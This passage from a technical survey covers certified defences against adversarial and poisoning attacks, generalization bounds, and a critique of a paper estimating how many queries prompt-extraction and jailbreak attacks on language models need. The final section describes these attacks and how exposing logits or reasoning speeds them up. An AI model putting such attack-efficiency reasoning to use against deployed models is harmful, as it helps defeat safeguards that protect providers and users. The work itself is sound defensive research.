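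Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, solve this with the composition rules of differential privacy. Each step looks at the input only through fresh Gaussian noise, and may use the results of earlier steps in any way. If the noise levels are $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, the whole defence has the same radius as a single step with noise

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2+\dots+1/\sigma_k^2}}.$$

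KL divergence shows why. Once the first step has produced a particular result, the second step runs in the same way for $x$ and $x'$, so the divergences of the two steps add. Noise levels of 1.0 and 0.577 give $r^2/2+3r^2/2=2r^2$, the same as one step with noise 0.5, so a 90% vote again certifies a radius of 0.641. Lyu and colleagues prove the result for the whole trade-off curve between the two kinds of error in telling $x$ from $x'$, which preserves the tight radius. They conclude that adaptivity does not reduce the certified radius, because $k$ noisy measurements chosen in advance would average to the same effective noise.

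The theorem can be applied to an attacker who may change every pixel by up to $r_\infty$. In an image with $d$ values, these changes can add up to a straight-line distance of $\sqrt d\,r_\infty$, so ordinary smoothing gives only a weak guarantee. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so even a radius of 3.0 covers pixel changes of only about 2/255. Earlier work proved that the factor $\sqrt d$ is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

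The two-step defence reduces the number of values that count:

1. Add noise to the image, and let a network compute a mask $w$ with a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise, scaled down in proportion to $\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$.
3. Classify a weighted average of the two noisy images, and take the majority answer over many runs.

After masking, the attacker can move the image by at most $\|w\|_2\,r_\infty$. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, that distance is half what it would be without the mask, so half the noise gives the same guarantee. The classifier then receives a less noisy version of the part of the image that matters. Masking doesn't help against an attacker limited by $\ell_2$ distance, who can concentrate the whole perturbation on the pixels that the mask keeps.

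The method raised ordinary accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a CIFAR-10 benchmark that Lyu and colleagues designed to reward adaptivity, and gained up to 7.7 points on photographs of faces. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to diffusion models. The model starts from pure noise and gradually reconstructs the image, using a noisy version of the input at each guiding step, and a privacy filter keeps the total divergence below a limit fixed in advance.

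### Certificates against poisoned training data

The same reasoning applies when the attacker alters the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants altered examples in the training set so that a trigger added to a later input produces a wrong answer. Smoothing then covers the whole training set together with the test input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats smoothing as a general comparison of two noise distributions, which need not be Gaussian or be applied to images.

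Rose and Oprea let the attacker alter up to $m$ of $n$ training examples, each by at most a distance $\epsilon$, and also change labels or the test input within separate limits. The defender trains many models, each on $k$ examples drawn at random with replacement and usually with noise added, and combines their predictions by vote. Altered training examples don't affect a model whose sample contains none of them. If a sample does contain some, the added noise hides part of the alteration.

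Without added noise, a sample of $k$ training examples contains at least one of the $m$ altered ones with probability $1-(1-m/n)^k$, and the vote shares can't change by more than this. On MNIST, with $n=60{,}000$ training images and $k=100$, a class with 90% of a two-class vote still wins as long as this probability is below 0.4, so the attacker can rewrite any 305 images without changing the answer.

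If each alteration is limited in size, noise extends the guarantee. A sample with $s$ altered examples has moved by at most $\epsilon\sqrt s$, so the total variation between the clean and poisoned versions of the whole procedure is at most

$$\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s\text{ altered examples drawn}]\,\Big(2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt s}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big).$$

Suppose the attacker alters 600 images (1%), each by at most 0.5, and $\sigma=0.5$. Without noise, the vote could change by 0.634, so nothing is certified. With noise, the sum bounds the change at 0.288, so a 90% vote is safe. But noise also makes the models less accurate, so the vote may fall below 90%. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea found that noise greatly increased the certified share of poisoned examples at $\epsilon=1$ but gave almost no gain at $\epsilon=2$.

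Their account of slack identifies two places where the certificate can lose ground. One is the choice of divergence, and hockey-stick divergences at every order remove that loss. The other is the sum over samples. It averages the divergences between matching samples, but a model sees only the examples in its sample, not their positions in the training set. Let $i$ identify which positions were drawn, let $\theta_i$ be the probability of that draw, and let $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ be the resulting distributions with and without poisoning. The slack is exactly

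$$\sum_i\theta_i D_f(\mu_i\|\nu_i)-D_f(\mu\|\nu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the overall mixtures. The first term is the divergence for an observer who also learns $i$, and the second is the divergence for one who doesn't. By the data processing inequality the difference is never negative.

The slack between the sum and the true divergence can reach 1. Suppose the training set has two examples, a sample consists of one, and an attacker swaps the two examples' positions. The swap changes every matching pair completely, so the sum is 1. But a random draw from the set has the same distribution as before, so the true divergence is 0. The slack is zero when the positions of the drawn examples can always be determined from the examples themselves. Without added noise, this is possible if all clean and altered examples are different. Noise makes the examples harder to tell apart, so some slack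 usually returns.

Rose and Oprea exactly reproduce an earlier certificate, BagFlip. The analysis also explains why BagFlip's models may be more robust than it certifies. Its proof assumes an observer who knows which positions were drawn, but the models don't use that information.

In a test with the digits 1 and 7, the new method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% against backdoor attacks on 2% of the training set. An earlier method, RAB, which adds noise to the full training set, gave no useful certificate beyond 0.5%. However, a classifier that always predicts the more common digit is right at least 50% of the time, regardless of poisoning. The guarantees also take a lot of computation, since they required 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

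### Latent spaces close to a Gaussian mixture

Emmanouilidis and colleagues use KL divergence in another way and add no noise at test time. A pretrained encoder converts each image into 128 features, and they fit one Gaussian to the features of each class. They assign a new image to the class whose Gaussian best fits its features. If two classes have round Gaussians of equal width, the boundary between them is flat, and the certified distance in feature space is the distance from the image's features to that boundary. Dividing that distance by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image gives a certified radius for the image itself.

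Real features aren't exactly Gaussian. Let $P$ be their true distribution and $Q$ the fitted mixture. If $D(P\|Q)\le\kappa$ nats, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\text{certified share under }P\;\ge\;\text{certified share under }Q-\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the probability of a feature list having a certificate can't differ between $P$ and $Q$ by more than the total variation. This argument gave the loosest of the four bounds for the 90% vote, and here too it requires a very small divergence. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 percentage point requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats. If the 128 features were independent and each contributed only 0.01 nats, the total would be 1.28 nats and the permitted loss 80 points. At 2 nats the permitted loss reaches 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed Mardia's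 test, which checks for asymmetry and unusual tails, but passing it doesn't limit the KL divergence.

The measured results don't depend on this bound, however. The classification rule returns the same label throughout the certified distance whatever distribution the features have, so the share of test images certified is a direct estimate of the certified share under $P$. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 90.1% ordinary accuracy and certified accuracies of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The best smoothing results in the same comparison were 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5% at those radii. On ImageNet, the method certified 45.7% at radius 1.0, well below DensePure.

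These figures depend on the Lipschitz constant, which the method estimates from sampled gradients using CLEVER. A certificate needs a proven upper bound on that constant. If the true constant is twice the estimate, the true radius is half the reported one, and an image certified at 0.5 is safe only up to 0.25. The randomized smoothing figures also come from samples, but the Clopper–Pearson bound limits the chance that they are too high. CLEVER gives no such limit, so the 78.2% at radius 0.5 is only an estimate of certified accuracy.

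## Bounds on adversarial loss for unseen data

An attack measures the loss only on the attacked images, and a smoothing certificate covers one image at a time. A network can resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) note in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* that adversarial training often leads to this problem, called robust overfitting. Generalization bounds give an upper limit on the difference between the loss on the training data and the expected loss on new data from the same source.

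### How information in the weights limits the gap

Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ independent examples and $W$ the weights that training produces from it. Write $L_S(W)$ for the average loss on $S$ and $L(W)$ for the expected loss on a new example. The expected generalization gap is $g=\mathbb E[L(W)-L_S(W)]$. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, limit this gap by the mutual information between $S$ and $W$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the proof runs as follows:

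1. Compare true pairs, in which the weights come from training on $S$, with shuffled pairs, in which they come from a different training set. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality behind MINE holds for any score, so choose $f=\lambda\,(L(W)-L_S(W))$ with some positive $\lambda$.
2. In true pairs, the average score is $\lambda g$.
3. In shuffled pairs, the weights are independent of $S$, so $L_S(W)$ is an ordinary average of $n$ independent losses with mean $L(W)$. Hoeffding's lemma then limits the average of $e^f$ to $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$.
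4. The inequality becomes $I(S;W)\ge \lambda g-\lambda^2/(8n)$. The right-hand side is largest at $\lambda=4ng$, where it equals $2ng^2$.

Solving for the gap gives

$$g\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}},$$

with the information in nats. The same limit holds for $-g$. (Xu and Raginsky use $L_S(W)$ alone as the score. This leaves a hole in their proof, because $L(W)$ can differ between one set of weights and another. Subtracting it first closes the hole.)

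With 50,000 training images, 10,000 nats of information limit the gap to 0.32. The limit reaches 1 at 100,000 nats, or 2 nats per image, and is vacuous from there on because two losses in $[0,1]$ can't differ by more than 1. A million nats, for example, give a limit of 3.2. A limit of one percentage point requires the information to be at most 10 nats.

Ten nats is very little for a neural network. If training only picks the best of 1,000 networks fixed in advance, the weights carry at most $\ln 1000=6.9$ nats of information about the training data, and the gap is at most 0.8 points. But a network with a million 32-bit weights could carry 22 million nats, so counting its possible weights limits the gap only to about 1,500 points.

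The inequality itself can be nearly tight. Suppose the training set is one toss of a fair coin, and the "network" is a guess at the next toss that agrees with the training toss 60% of the time. The expected loss is 0.4 on the training toss and 0.5 on a new toss, so the true gap is 0.1. The mutual information between the guess and the training toss is 0.0201 nats, which gives a bound of 0.1003 on the gap.

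The bound can also be very loose. A network could store its whole training set in digits of its weights that don't affect its answers, which would raise $I(S;W)$ enormously and leave the gap unchanged. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes a remedy that counts only the information that the network's losses reveal about which examples it trained on. The mutual information can also be infinite even where generalization is easy to prove, as *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) mentions. Conditional mutual information is always finite. To define it, a coin toss picks one example from each of $n$ pairs for training, and the conditional mutual information is how much the weights reveal about the tosses to someone who knows all the examples. It can't exceed $n\ln 2$ nats, but the resulting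 bound may still be useless. The same proof limits the gap to $\sqrt{2I/n}$ in this setting, where $I$ is the conditional mutual information, and this limit is 1.18 when the weights reveal every toss.

The bound also applies to the average gap over possible training sets, while a user has one network trained on one set. Xu and Raginsky prove a version for a single run, but it needs far more data. With 10 nats of information, it takes about 41,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. With that many examples, the bound on the average gap is 0.011.

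### Applying the bound to adversarial loss

The proof requires only that the loss lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the weights and one example. The highest classification loss in an image's ball meets both conditions, so the same bound holds for adversarial loss. Neither the ball's radius $r$ nor the number of pixels appears in the bound, but the radius still has an indirect effect. A larger radius raises the training loss and, if the network trains on attacked images, may change how much information the weights contain about the data.

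It isn't clear whether adversarial training raises or lowers $I(S;W)$, the mutual information between the training set and the learned weights. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) reports that the Fisher information in the weights, which measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to small changes in them, falls as the training radius grows. Hosseini and colleagues derive a bound from stability, which is how much replacing one training example changes the result. Their bound grows with both the attack's strength and the number of training steps. It covers convex losses and was tested on logistic regression. The two results are compatible because Fisher information is only a proxy for $I(S;W)$, and an upper bound on the generalization gap can fall while the gap itself grows.

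The larger difficulty is that nobody knows $I(S;W)$ for a real network. One training run gives a single pair $(S,W)$, so a direct estimate would require many runs on fresh training sets. The guarantee also requires an upper bound on $I(S;W)$, but MINE and similar estimators are designed to give lower bounds. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) uses a bound of this type to motivate adding noise to the weights, but says that its information term is almost impossible to estimate directly. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) also describes controlling $I(S;W)$ as the main challenge in bounding ordinary loss.

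### Replacing mutual information with a computable divergence

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the estimation problem. The analyst chooses a distribution $P$ over weights, the prior, without looking at $S$. Training on $S$ then produces another distribution $Q$, the posterior, and the classifier draws its weights from $Q$. Xu and Raginsky's work contains the link between the two kinds of bound:

$$\mathbb E_S\big[D(Q\,\|\,P)\big]=I(S;W)+D(P_W\,\|\,P),$$

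where $P_W$ is the overall distribution of weights across training sets. The average divergence from the prior is thus never smaller than the mutual information, however badly the analyst chose the prior. Unlike the mutual information, the divergence for one training run is easy to calculate when both distributions are Gaussian.

In its usual form, the theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, for all posteriors at once:

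$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L\,\|\,L\big)\;\le\;\frac{D(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\hat L$ and $L$ are the training loss and the expected loss on new data, both averaged over weights drawn from $Q$, and kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities of heads $\hat L$ and $L$. The bound on $L$ is the largest value that satisfies the inequality above. Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but weaker bound, $L\le\hat L+\sqrt{B/2}$, where $B$ is the right-hand side of the inequality above.

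Suppose that training moves the weights a distance of 0.3 from the prior's mean, and that both distributions add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every weight. The divergence is $0.3^2/(2\times0.01^2)=450$ nats, by the formula used earlier for two noisy images. With 15,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, a training loss of 20% gives a limit of 31.0%, or 32.4% in the simpler form. With no training errors, the limits are 3.0% and 12.4%, so the choice of form matters most for accurate networks. If the weight noise is ten times smaller, the divergence rises to 45,000 nats, and the limit in the tighter form is 95% even with no training errors.

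More weight noise therefore improves the generalization term, but it can make the network easier to attack. An attacker who can move the input by $r$ can change a linear classifier's score by up to $r$ times the length of its weight vector, and noise makes that vector longer on average. For example, a 100-dimensional vector of length 1 grows to a length of about 1.4 when noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to each weight.

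### A guarantee for one attack procedure

These formulas need the adversarial loss on the training set, which is a maximum that nobody can calculate for most networks. The theorem still applies if we use the loss that 20-step PGD finds on each training image, because that loss is also a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the weights and one example. But the bound then covers only the loss that the same procedure will cause on new images, and another attack may cause more.

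The error can be large. The undefended CIFAR-10 networks of Korshunova and colleagues looked robust under a single run of PGD but fell to 0% accuracy under stronger attacks. If such a network had a PGD loss of 50% on its training images and the generalization term added 5 points, the resulting 55% would correctly bound the loss under that PGD attack on new images, but the adversarial loss would still be 100%. More training data would shrink the 5-point term but would not close the 45-point gap between the bound and the adversarial loss.

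*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) replaces the maximum over perturbations with random draws. It assigns each image a distribution of perturbations and bounds either the loss on one draw or the loss on the worst of $n$ draws. Both quantities are at most the adversarial loss, and they can be far below it. If 1% of the draws for an image cause an error, a single draw causes one 1% of the time and at least one of 100 draws does so 63% of the time, but an attacker who picks the worst perturbation succeeds every time.

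Viallard and colleagues used majority votes of decision trees in their experiments. In one, the trees distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and the attacker could move each image a straight-line distance of 1. They used about 7,000 images to build the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to learn the voting weights and calculate the bound. To draw perturbations, they ran PGD and added 100 different samples of slight random noise to the result. The table gives results for the single-draw bound when each tree casts a yes-or-no vote.

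| Defence during training | Measured loss under ordinary PGD | Measured loss on random draws | Bound for random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 26.3% | 57.7% |
| Random noise | 15.1% | 15.1% | 35.5% |
| PGD with slight noise | 2.8% | 2.1% | 6.5% |

For the worst of 100 draws, the PGD-trained vote had a measured loss of 2.5% and a bound of 13.7%. An easier-to-optimize version of the bound was 14.3% when the trees gave yes-or-no votes, but 138.9% when they gave graded scores.

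The theorem doesn't support a guarantee on the ordinary adversarial loss, though Viallard and colleagues take the apparent tightness of their 6.5% bound, beside a measured loss of 2.8%, as support for one. The perturbation distribution must be independent of the 5,000 images that determine the final vote, so the PGD perturbations behind the bound come from an attack on the prior's vote, whereas an adaptive attacker would attack the final vote. The first row of the table also gives reason to doubt PGD as a measure of adversarial loss. The random draws caused more errors than PGD alone, so PGD had missed some adversarial inputs, unless the added noise moved some images slightly outside the ball.

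A separate result shows that the adversarial loss exceeds the single-draw loss by at most the total variation between the distributions of randomly perturbed and worst-case images. But if the original images come from a finite set, as 8-bit pictures do, and the random noise is continuous, the chance of drawing exactly a worst-case image is zero. The total variation is then 1, so the bound does not limit the adversarial loss.

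### A certified training loss

To hold for every attack, a guarantee must use a training loss at least as high as the true adversarial loss on the training data. In the workshop paper *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023) apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the true adversarial loss, then replace its maximum over attacks, which they can't compute, with a certificate from randomized smoothing. The full version, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024), develops the method and tests it further.

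Their certified loss is 0 if the smoothed network classifies an image correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$, and 1 otherwise. It is at least the adversarial loss for every image and every set of weights, so

$$L_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;L_{\text{cert}}\;\le\;\text{the PAC-Bayes bound computed from }\hat L_{\text{cert}}.$$

Mustafa and colleagues still use PGD during training to find weights that are likely to have a low certified loss. A weak attack at this stage can lead to a worse posterior, but it can't invalidate the result, because the theorem holds for all posteriors.

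The calculation takes several layers of sampling:

1. Draw 300 networks from the posterior.
2. Find each network's certified loss on every training image by randomized smoothing, with 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 more to count its votes.
3. Raise the resulting average to allow for certificates that fail by chance and for having drawn only 300 networks, then apply the PAC-Bayes formula.

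Mustafa and colleagues tested a network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10, with image noise of 0.5. For radii up to 1.4, they reported bounds below 100% on both datasets, only slightly above the certified loss on held-out images. They plotted the bounds without giving exact figures. The gap between the training certificate and the bound was about the same for the two networks despite their difference in size. Adversarial training lowered the certified loss but hardly affected the gap.

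The allowance in step 3 for drawing a limited number of networks depends on how many are drawn, but the theorem in the main text divides by the number of training images. With a certified training loss of 40%, the correct allowance for 300 networks is about 9 percentage points. Dividing by the 15,000 CIFAR-10 images used for the bound would make it about 1 point, so a curve calculated that way would be too low.

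### What the repair costs

The certified loss counts an image as an error whenever the certificate fails, even if no attack can change the answer. For Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model at radius 0.5, this could raise the loss by as much as 18 points, and a larger training set wouldn't remove that excess. The noise level also limits the radius that can be certified. With noise of 0.25, even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the certified radius is only 0.80 at the confidence level Mustafa and colleagues use. In their tests at that noise level, the bounds collapsed at radii of about 0.7 and above.

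It is unknown how loose the bounds are, because the paper reports PGD losses only for networks without smoothing. Those losses were consistently higher than the certified training losses of the smoothed networks. Since a PGD loss is a lower bound on a network's adversarial loss and a certified loss is an upper bound, the smoothed networks were more robust on the training images, apart from sampling error. Measuring how loose the bounds are would require attacking the smoothed networks.

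The method also depends heavily on its prior. For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues trained the prior's mean on 70% of the training images and used the other 30% for the posterior and the bound. With a prior that was not trained on any data, the trained network did no better than guessing. Training without a penalty on the divergence lowered the training error but made the bounds vacuous.

This makes a held-out test set a serious alternative. If the analyst stops after the first 70% and fixes a single smoothed network, the remaining 15,000 images are fresh data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the expected certified loss is then at most 1.2 points above the average on those images, with 99% confidence and no divergence term. The test needs about 150 million passes through the network, compared with 45 billion for 300 networks. The PAC-Bayes method, however, can use the last 15,000 images to improve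 the network as well as test it. The analyst still needs a certificate with a held-out set, because PGD can miss adversarial examples on fresh images too.

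## Bits leaked per query to a language model

The bounds discussed so far limit how often a model is wrong. Information theory can also give a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs. If each reply from a language model reveals only a little about something hidden, such as the developer's instructions, an attacker needs many replies to work it out.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for the smallest possible number. Let $T$ be the target the attacker wants to learn, and let $Z$ be a reply together with anything else the service shows. Suppose that no query yields more than $I$ bits of mutual information between $Z$ and $T$. Their theorem claims that an attacker who wants to be wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ needs at least

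$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries, even if each query depends on the earlier replies. With 0.1 bits per reply and an error of 1%, that is 67 queries. A second theorem claims that the best attack comes within a constant of this number, so that the bound is essentially tight.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) recommends the formula for choosing how much of a model's output to show and how many queries to allow. But the formula is wrong for a target with few possible values, and the paper's experiments don't test the part that is wrong.

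### Seven models and four levels of disclosure

Kaneko and Baldwin attacked GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract the developer's hidden instructions, make the model produce harmful content (a jailbreak), or recover articles that further training was meant to erase. An extraction counted as successful if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original. A jailbreak counted if an automatic classifier flagged the reply as harmful.

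The attacker saw one of four sets of signals:

- the answer text only
- the text and the logits, which here give the model's probability for each token
- the text and the thinking process, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer
- all three.

Adaptive attacks revised each request based on earlier replies. Non-adaptive attacks submitted paraphrases of the same request until one worked. All attacks stopped after at most 2,000 queries. To estimate the information per reply, Kaneko and Baldwin trained the MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE estimators and kept the highest of the three values.

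With only the answer text visible, attacks needed about a thousand queries. Adding the logits cut this to about a hundred, and showing the thinking process cut it to a few dozen. (The paper's conclusion puts the starting figure for jailbreaks in the thousands, which is hard to square with the limit of 2,000.)

They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line for each model. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries.

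| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, non-adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2, 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

Kaneko and Baldwin claim that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1, but their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. With this many regressions, one such value could easily occur by chance. They also report that no adaptive attack fell below the line given by their formula, and they treat both findings as confirmation of the theorem.

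### Checking the formula on a single bit

The check below is this reference's own calculation. The conference version by Kaneko and Baldwin states its independence assumptions more clearly but contains the same proof. A search in October 2026 found no correction, published critique or public review.

Suppose the target is a fair bit and a single reply reveals it exactly. One query then gives zero error, but the formula requires $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ queries for an error of 1%, because each reply carries 1 bit.

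The formula also fails when replies are noisy. Suppose each reply states the bit but is wrong 45% of the time, independently of the others. Each reply then carries 0.00723 bits, so by the formula, an attacker needs about 919 queries. But an attacker who takes the majority answer from about 540 replies is wrong only 1% of the time, and one who stops as soon as one answer leads the other by 23 replies has the same error rate with about 225 queries on average.

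The proof starts correctly from Fano's inequality. For a fair bit, this gives

$$N I \;\ge\; 1 - h(\varepsilon),$$

where $h$ is the binary entropy. At an error of 1% the right-hand side is 0.919 bits, so the attacker needs at least 127 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin next point out that $h(\varepsilon)$ is smaller than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. This is true, but they conclude from it that $NI$ is at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which doesn't follow. The inequality subtracts $h(\varepsilon)$ from 1 bit. Knowing that the subtracted amount is below 6.64 bits shows only that $NI$ is above −5.64 bits. The conclusion can't be right for a fair bit anyway, because all the replies together can never carry more than 1 bit about it.

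For a target with $K$ equally likely values, the common form of Fano's inequality gives

$$N I \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1.$$

The paper derives its formula from this inequality by assuming that $K$ is large enough for the right-hand side to be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. At an error of 1%, the target must have at least 211 possible values. A hidden prompt has far more, so the assumption holds, but the formula gives a weaker bound than the inequality. For a four-digit code, the inequality gives a minimum of $12.2/I$ queries, while the formula gives only $6.6/I$. For a jailbreak, the paper's target is a flag with two values, success or failure, so the assumption never holds.

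The argument for continuous targets has a similar gap. The paper claims that $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ becomes the largest term as $\varepsilon$ shrinks with the required precision held fixed. But its inequality contains no such term, and the right-hand side approaches a constant.

### Where the logarithm of the error belongs

The numerator $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ does appear in a correct bound, but there the denominator is a KL divergence. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the distribution of replies when the bit is 1 and the distribution when it is 0, and suppose it is the same in both directions, as it is for the 45% channel. Each reply adds $D$ to the total divergence. By the data processing inequality, the attacker's final guess can't have a larger divergence than the replies behind it. If the guess is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for either value of the bit, then

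$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\ge\; \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{D}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the numerator is close to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. In the 45% example, $D$ is 0.0290 bits, so the attacker needs at least 224 queries on average. Stopping at a lead of 23 is therefore almost optimal.

Unlike mutual information, KL divergence measures how fast evidence for the true value accumulates. A channel that returns a blank 99.28% of the time and the exact bit otherwise carries 0.00723 bits per reply, the same as the 45% channel. But its KL divergence is infinite, because a single readable reply rules out one value completely.

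| Queries needed | Error of 1% | Error of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and Baldwin's formula | 919 | 2,758 |
| Majority vote, replies wrong 45% of the time | about 540 | about 2,250 |
| Sequential test, replies wrong 45% of the time (average) | 225 | 690 |
| Sequential test, mostly blank replies (average) | 136 | 138 |
| Lower limit from Fano's inequality | 127 | 138 |

When some replies are wrong, the attacker needs more evidence, and therefore more queries, to reach a smaller error. If the unusable replies are blank instead, the attacker can wait for the first readable one, so the permitted error hardly affects the number of queries. Fano's inequality gives the same lower bound for both channels, and the mostly blank channel nearly reaches it.

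The claim that the bound is tight also rests on confusing mutual information with KL divergence. The paper states that for a fair bit the mutual information equals the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. Its appendix defines mutual information as an expected log-likelihood ratio, which is a KL divergence. In fact, the mutual information about a fair bit is at most half of either divergence, and about a quarter when replies reveal little. For small enough errors, a sequential test on independent replies therefore needs at most half the supposed minimum number of queries, and about a quarter when leakage is weak.

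Statisticians have long known the correct rates. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* is the study of how to identify the true hypothesis by choosing each measurement in light of earlier results, and Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, trace it to work by Wald and Chernoff. They generalize a bound that Burnashev proved for sending messages over a noisy line. For $M$ equally likely hypotheses, the two main terms are

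$$\frac{\log_2 M}{I_{\max}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{D_{\max}}.$$

The sum reflects the two phases of Burnashev's scheme. The receiver first narrows the possibilities to one candidate, at a speed set by mutual information, and then tests that candidate, at a speed set by KL divergence. For example, an attacker might be able to ask any yes-or-no question about a secret with 1,024 possible values (ten bits), but get wrong answers 45% of the time. Finding a candidate then takes roughly 1,380 queries, and confirming it with a 1% chance of error takes another 230. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula still gives 919 queries, which is too low for this secret and about four times too high for a one-bit secret.

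*Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) compares fixed-length tests, tests that stop when the evidence is strong enough, and tests that also choose their measurements along the way. In all three, the cost grows with the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong answer, but the coefficients differ. For an attacker who mixes several kinds of query, *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) divides the logarithm by the KL divergence that the best mix guarantees between the true hypothesis and its closest alternative.

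### What the slopes support

The slopes near −1 don't test the faulty part of the formula. Any rule of the form $N = c/I$ has a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, whether $c$ is 6.64, a quarter of that, or the 0.919 from Fano's inequality. The correct theory also predicts this slope for a fair bit with weak leakage, because $D$ is then about $4I$.

The line is too high for a binary target. Every adaptive attack stayed above it only because none was efficient enough to fall below it, so these results also do not confirm that the line is correct. The line's height also depends on $\varepsilon$, for which the paper gives no number. An error of 10% instead of 1% would halve the height.

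The non-adaptive attacks have flat slopes because paraphrasing does not use the logits. Showing the logits therefore raises the estimated leakage but leaves the number of queries unchanged.

For jailbreaks, it is unclear what the attacker is supposed to learn. The proof treats $T$ as a fixed hidden value, but the experiments use a flag that a classifier computes from a reply. Because the text of the reply determines the flag, showing the logits as well can't increase the true mutual information for a given set of replies. Any increase in the estimate must come from the estimator.

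Some of the inverse relation could arise even if the attacker learns nothing from failed replies. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1/1,000. The success flag then has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, and the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average. If the probability is 1/100, the entropy is 0.0808 bits and the average is 100 tries. The log-log slope between these two cases is −1.18.

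Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models choose words. Less randomness meant less leakage and more queries, again with slopes near −1. They describe the points as moving upwards in parallel. Taken literally, this means that with less randomness, attacks needed more queries even at the same leakage, so leakage alone doesn't determine how many queries an attack needs.

In the experiments, the number of queries an attack needed was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage per query across these models and adaptive attacks. A provider could use this relation to predict how many fewer queries the same attack would need if the service also showed logits.

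They don't support MBZUAI's suggestion to use the formula to set a safe limit on queries. In the 45% example, a provider who trusted the formula might allow 900 queries and expect the attacker's error to stay above 1%, but 225 are enough on average to reach that level. A safe limit also requires an upper bound on leakage, whereas the estimate of $I$ is the highest of three lower-bound estimates and may be below the true leakage. MBZUAI warns that the estimates are approximate and that response times or stored results can leak information the calculation leaves out.

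MBZUAI also repeats the paper's claim that the number of queries an attack needs drops suddenly, from about $1/\varepsilon$ when replies reveal almost nothing to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ once they reveal a little. The formula contains no such drop. If replies carry no information about a fair bit, the attacker is wrong half the time after any number of queries.

### The most revealing query

The theorem uses the most information that any query can yield, but the experiments estimate the average over the queries of particular attacks. An attacker who chooses the queries can get more than the average. Suppose a service accepts 100 kinds of request, of which one reveals a fair bit exactly and the other 99 reveal nothing about it. A request chosen at random yields 0.01 bits on average. With this average, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 92 queries, but an attacker who knows which request to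 make needs only one.

Adding up the information over several queries requires the chain rule:

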